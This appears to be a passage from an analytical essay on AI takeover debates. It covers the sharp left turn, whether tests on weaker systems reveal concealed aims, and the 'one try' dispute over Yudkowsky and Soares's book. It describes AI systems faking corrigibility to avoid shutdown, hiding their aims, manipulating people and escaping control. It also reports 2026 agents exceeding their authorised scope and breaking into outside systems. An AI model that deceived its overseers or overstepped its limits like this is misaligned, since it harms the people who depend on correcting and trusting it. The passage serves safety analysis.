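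He admitted that his view is inconvenient to test, because people who doubt it now may go on doubting it until it is too late. He wrote that a better theory of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain levels of ability without a turn. AI has since become far more capable with no clear turn, but he never said which levels he meant, so nobody can tell whether this should have changed his mind. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capability. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

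Victoria Krakovna and colleagues made the prediction easier to examine by dividing it into three claims:

1. An AI's abilities generalise to many fields for which nobody trained it.
2. Methods that kept earlier versions aligned stop working during this change.
3. People cannot intervene, because they don't notice in time or because they notice and find no solution in time.

They treated two further ideas as optional additions to the first claim: that abilities in different fields arrive together, and that they arrive in a single abrupt transition. So someone can accept all three main claims and still expect capability to rise smoothly. A smooth rise makes the change easier to notice but doesn't guarantee a solution.

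To explain how a developer could lose control suddenly, they suggested that the lack of one skill might be holding back progress in many fields. A system could know a lot and plan well but understand little about its own situation, including how developers train it and where they use it. Once it understood this, it could apply the rest of its knowledge to its own situation. But it could also gain this understanding gradually, as with other missing abilities.

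### What can developers learn from weaker systems?

If capability rises smoothly, developers can study a system half as capable as a dangerous one, and before that a system a quarter as capable. How much this helps depends on whether the weaker systems resemble the dangerous one in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky often stressed that developers must succeed on the first try because a failed attempt kills everyone. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah distinguished two readings of this claim. The first, that nobody gets a second try after building a misaligned superintelligence they can't control, is plainly true. The second, that work on controllable systems reveals almost nothing about that situation, is a much stronger claim, and Shah mostly rejected it.

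He saw three arguments for the stronger claim. Weaker systems might respond well to alignment methods only because they lack a core of general intelligence. They might already have the wrong aims and be cooperating to survive. Or a fast takeoff might leave too little time to study the last safe systems. The first and third arguments depend on some kind of jump, but the second could hold at any speed.

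Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. The organisers of the Dartmouth project in the 1950s hoped that a few researchers could make great progress towards AI in one summer. When that didn't happen, they learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI the following year.

This is a fair description of one failure, but AI researchers went on to have thousands more, and many of these ruled out a method or pointed to a better one. Yudkowsky also compares AI to rockets that blow up on their first few launches, which supports both sides of the argument more than he may have intended. SpaceX's first rocket failed three times and reached orbit on the fourth attempt, because its engineers found out what had gone wrong each time. But they were launching the real rocket each time, whereas AI developers can fail repeatedly only with systems weaker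 than the kind Yudkowsky is worried about.

Soares explained why success with a weak system can be ambiguous. A young AI might pass a test of whether it accepts correction for any of three reasons. It might be corrigible, meaning that it really does leave its developers free to correct it. It might be trying to do good and agree with them at that moment. Or it might want something else and calculate that giving way is safer than risking shutdown.

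How much a developer learns from the test depends on how many misaligned systems would fail it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is aligned, and an aligned system always lets people shut it down. If only a fifth of misaligned systems would also pass, a pass should raise the developer's confidence to 83%. If every misaligned system would pass, because all of them have reached the concealment phase, confidence should stay at 50%. Developers therefore learn the most by testing a system before it understands why passing might benefit it.

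Even an early warning may not help if fixing the problem takes too long. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a scenario in which DeepMind scales up a program like MuZero on games, text, images and robot tasks. The program starts making plans that involve people, and then visibly tries to manipulate them. In Yudkowsky's version, the company understands what is happening but can remove only the visible behaviour, not its cause. Meanwhile, AGI becomes easier for everyone else to build. Shah agreed that this would be a grim position if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky thought, but he did not think it was.

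Shah gave a more hopeful version in a December 2022 debate with Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Leahy expected systems to gain several abilities only above some level of intelligence, and expected these abilities to then raise their intelligence quickly. He thought one such ability could take a system beyond human control before it was even as coherent as a person. Shah replied that a system would have to be coherent to take over the world, and he thought it would take at least a year to get from an incoherent language model to one that was coherent enough.

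In Shah's story, developers spend years building tools to inspect models and training teams to use them before coherence starts to appear. When it does, the teams recognise it, search for situations in which the model would do something they don't want, and train it not to. Shah presented this as a future with a reasonable chance, not as the most likely one. Leahy complained that the story left all the difficulty to people in the future by assuming they would have tools nobody yet knew how to build. Leahy put the chance that AI would escape control and cause extinction or something similar at 90%, while Shah thought it less likely than not.

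Three doublings at four months each also take a year, so Shah's story is close to the first row of the table, where the developer had three months to spare because it could respond in six. Leahy's objection to the six-month response time is a good one, because a developer can't know how long an unsolved research problem will take, even though it can measure how fast capability is growing.

### Does having only one try depend on a jump?

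Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the claim about the first try in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Clara Collier objected in her review *More Was Possible* (Asterisk, September 2025) that the claim makes sense only if the dangerous system differs radically from everything before it. She argued that people will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She also complained that the book barely mentions fast takeoff, let alone defends it, though its conclusions depend on it. Yudkowsky told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that he did not think his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

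In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI defended Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He pointed out that the AI in its central story can't improve itself much until well after people have lost control, and said they wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers find so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Experience from earlier spaceflight is relevant, but people still get only one attempt. By the same reasoning, they would learn something from an AI that tried to take over and failed, but they wouldn't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

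Clara Collier conceded in a comment that she had misdescribed the role of an intelligence explosion, but she maintained that the book's story needs a large discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. One reader replied that every story of gradual progress must also include a first system whose plan succeeds. Later in the discussion, Collier also criticised the book's contrast between an AI's "deep" capabilities and its developers' "shallow" tricks. She argued that the deep side will of course win, but that this doesn't tell anyone how to recognise a deep solution.

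Harms is right that a smooth rise doesn't give anyone a second try at an irreversible test, but Collier is right that it should make the first try easier. If horizons double from one system to the next, the developer's methods have to keep working on a system twice as capable as the last one it tested, rather than eight times as capable, as they would after an eightfold jump. If methods fail gradually as systems improve, a developer will often see them weakening before they fail completely. The main exception is concealment, because a system may start to hide its aims after only a small gain in ability. The certainty in the book's title is therefore justified only if there is a large jump or a strong reason to expect undetected concealment, and Harms says it is a hard call whether the first dangerous system will be the first to scheme seriously.

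### Warnings in 2026

Agents from leading developers exceeded their authorised scope several times in 2026, and some broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI says it traced one July attack to its agents only after the victim had disclosed it. General capability was close to its trend that year, and none of these incidents followed an apparent sudden jump in reasoning. Developers can evidently lose control of particular agents for a while through ordinary progress and badly arranged tests.

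The incidents also count against the idea that people will see no warning signs before a disaster. These agents left records, outsiders noticed the damage, and developers paused some of their work. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

None of this shows that an alarm would go off for a system that was hiding its aims. Suppose ten systems have bad aims, and eight act on them openly while two conceal them. If the developer catches all eight, it will have caught every problem it knows about, but the two dangerous systems will still be running. The agents of 2026 may not have had bad aims in Yudkowsky's sense. A system can exceed its authority just by pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly, without trying to control its developer.

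Shelving a release also protects customers more than it protects the developer, which has already run the model to test it. Some of the year's incidents happened during tests. If a system can do harm during testing, its confinement has to be good enough before the first test, when the developer knows least about the system.

Holding back a model also helps only until a rival catches up. Suppose a rival is four months behind and better safeguards take six months to build. The rival will match the shelved model two months before the safeguards are ready. It could also wait, but only if its own tests detected the danger and it was willing to hold back.
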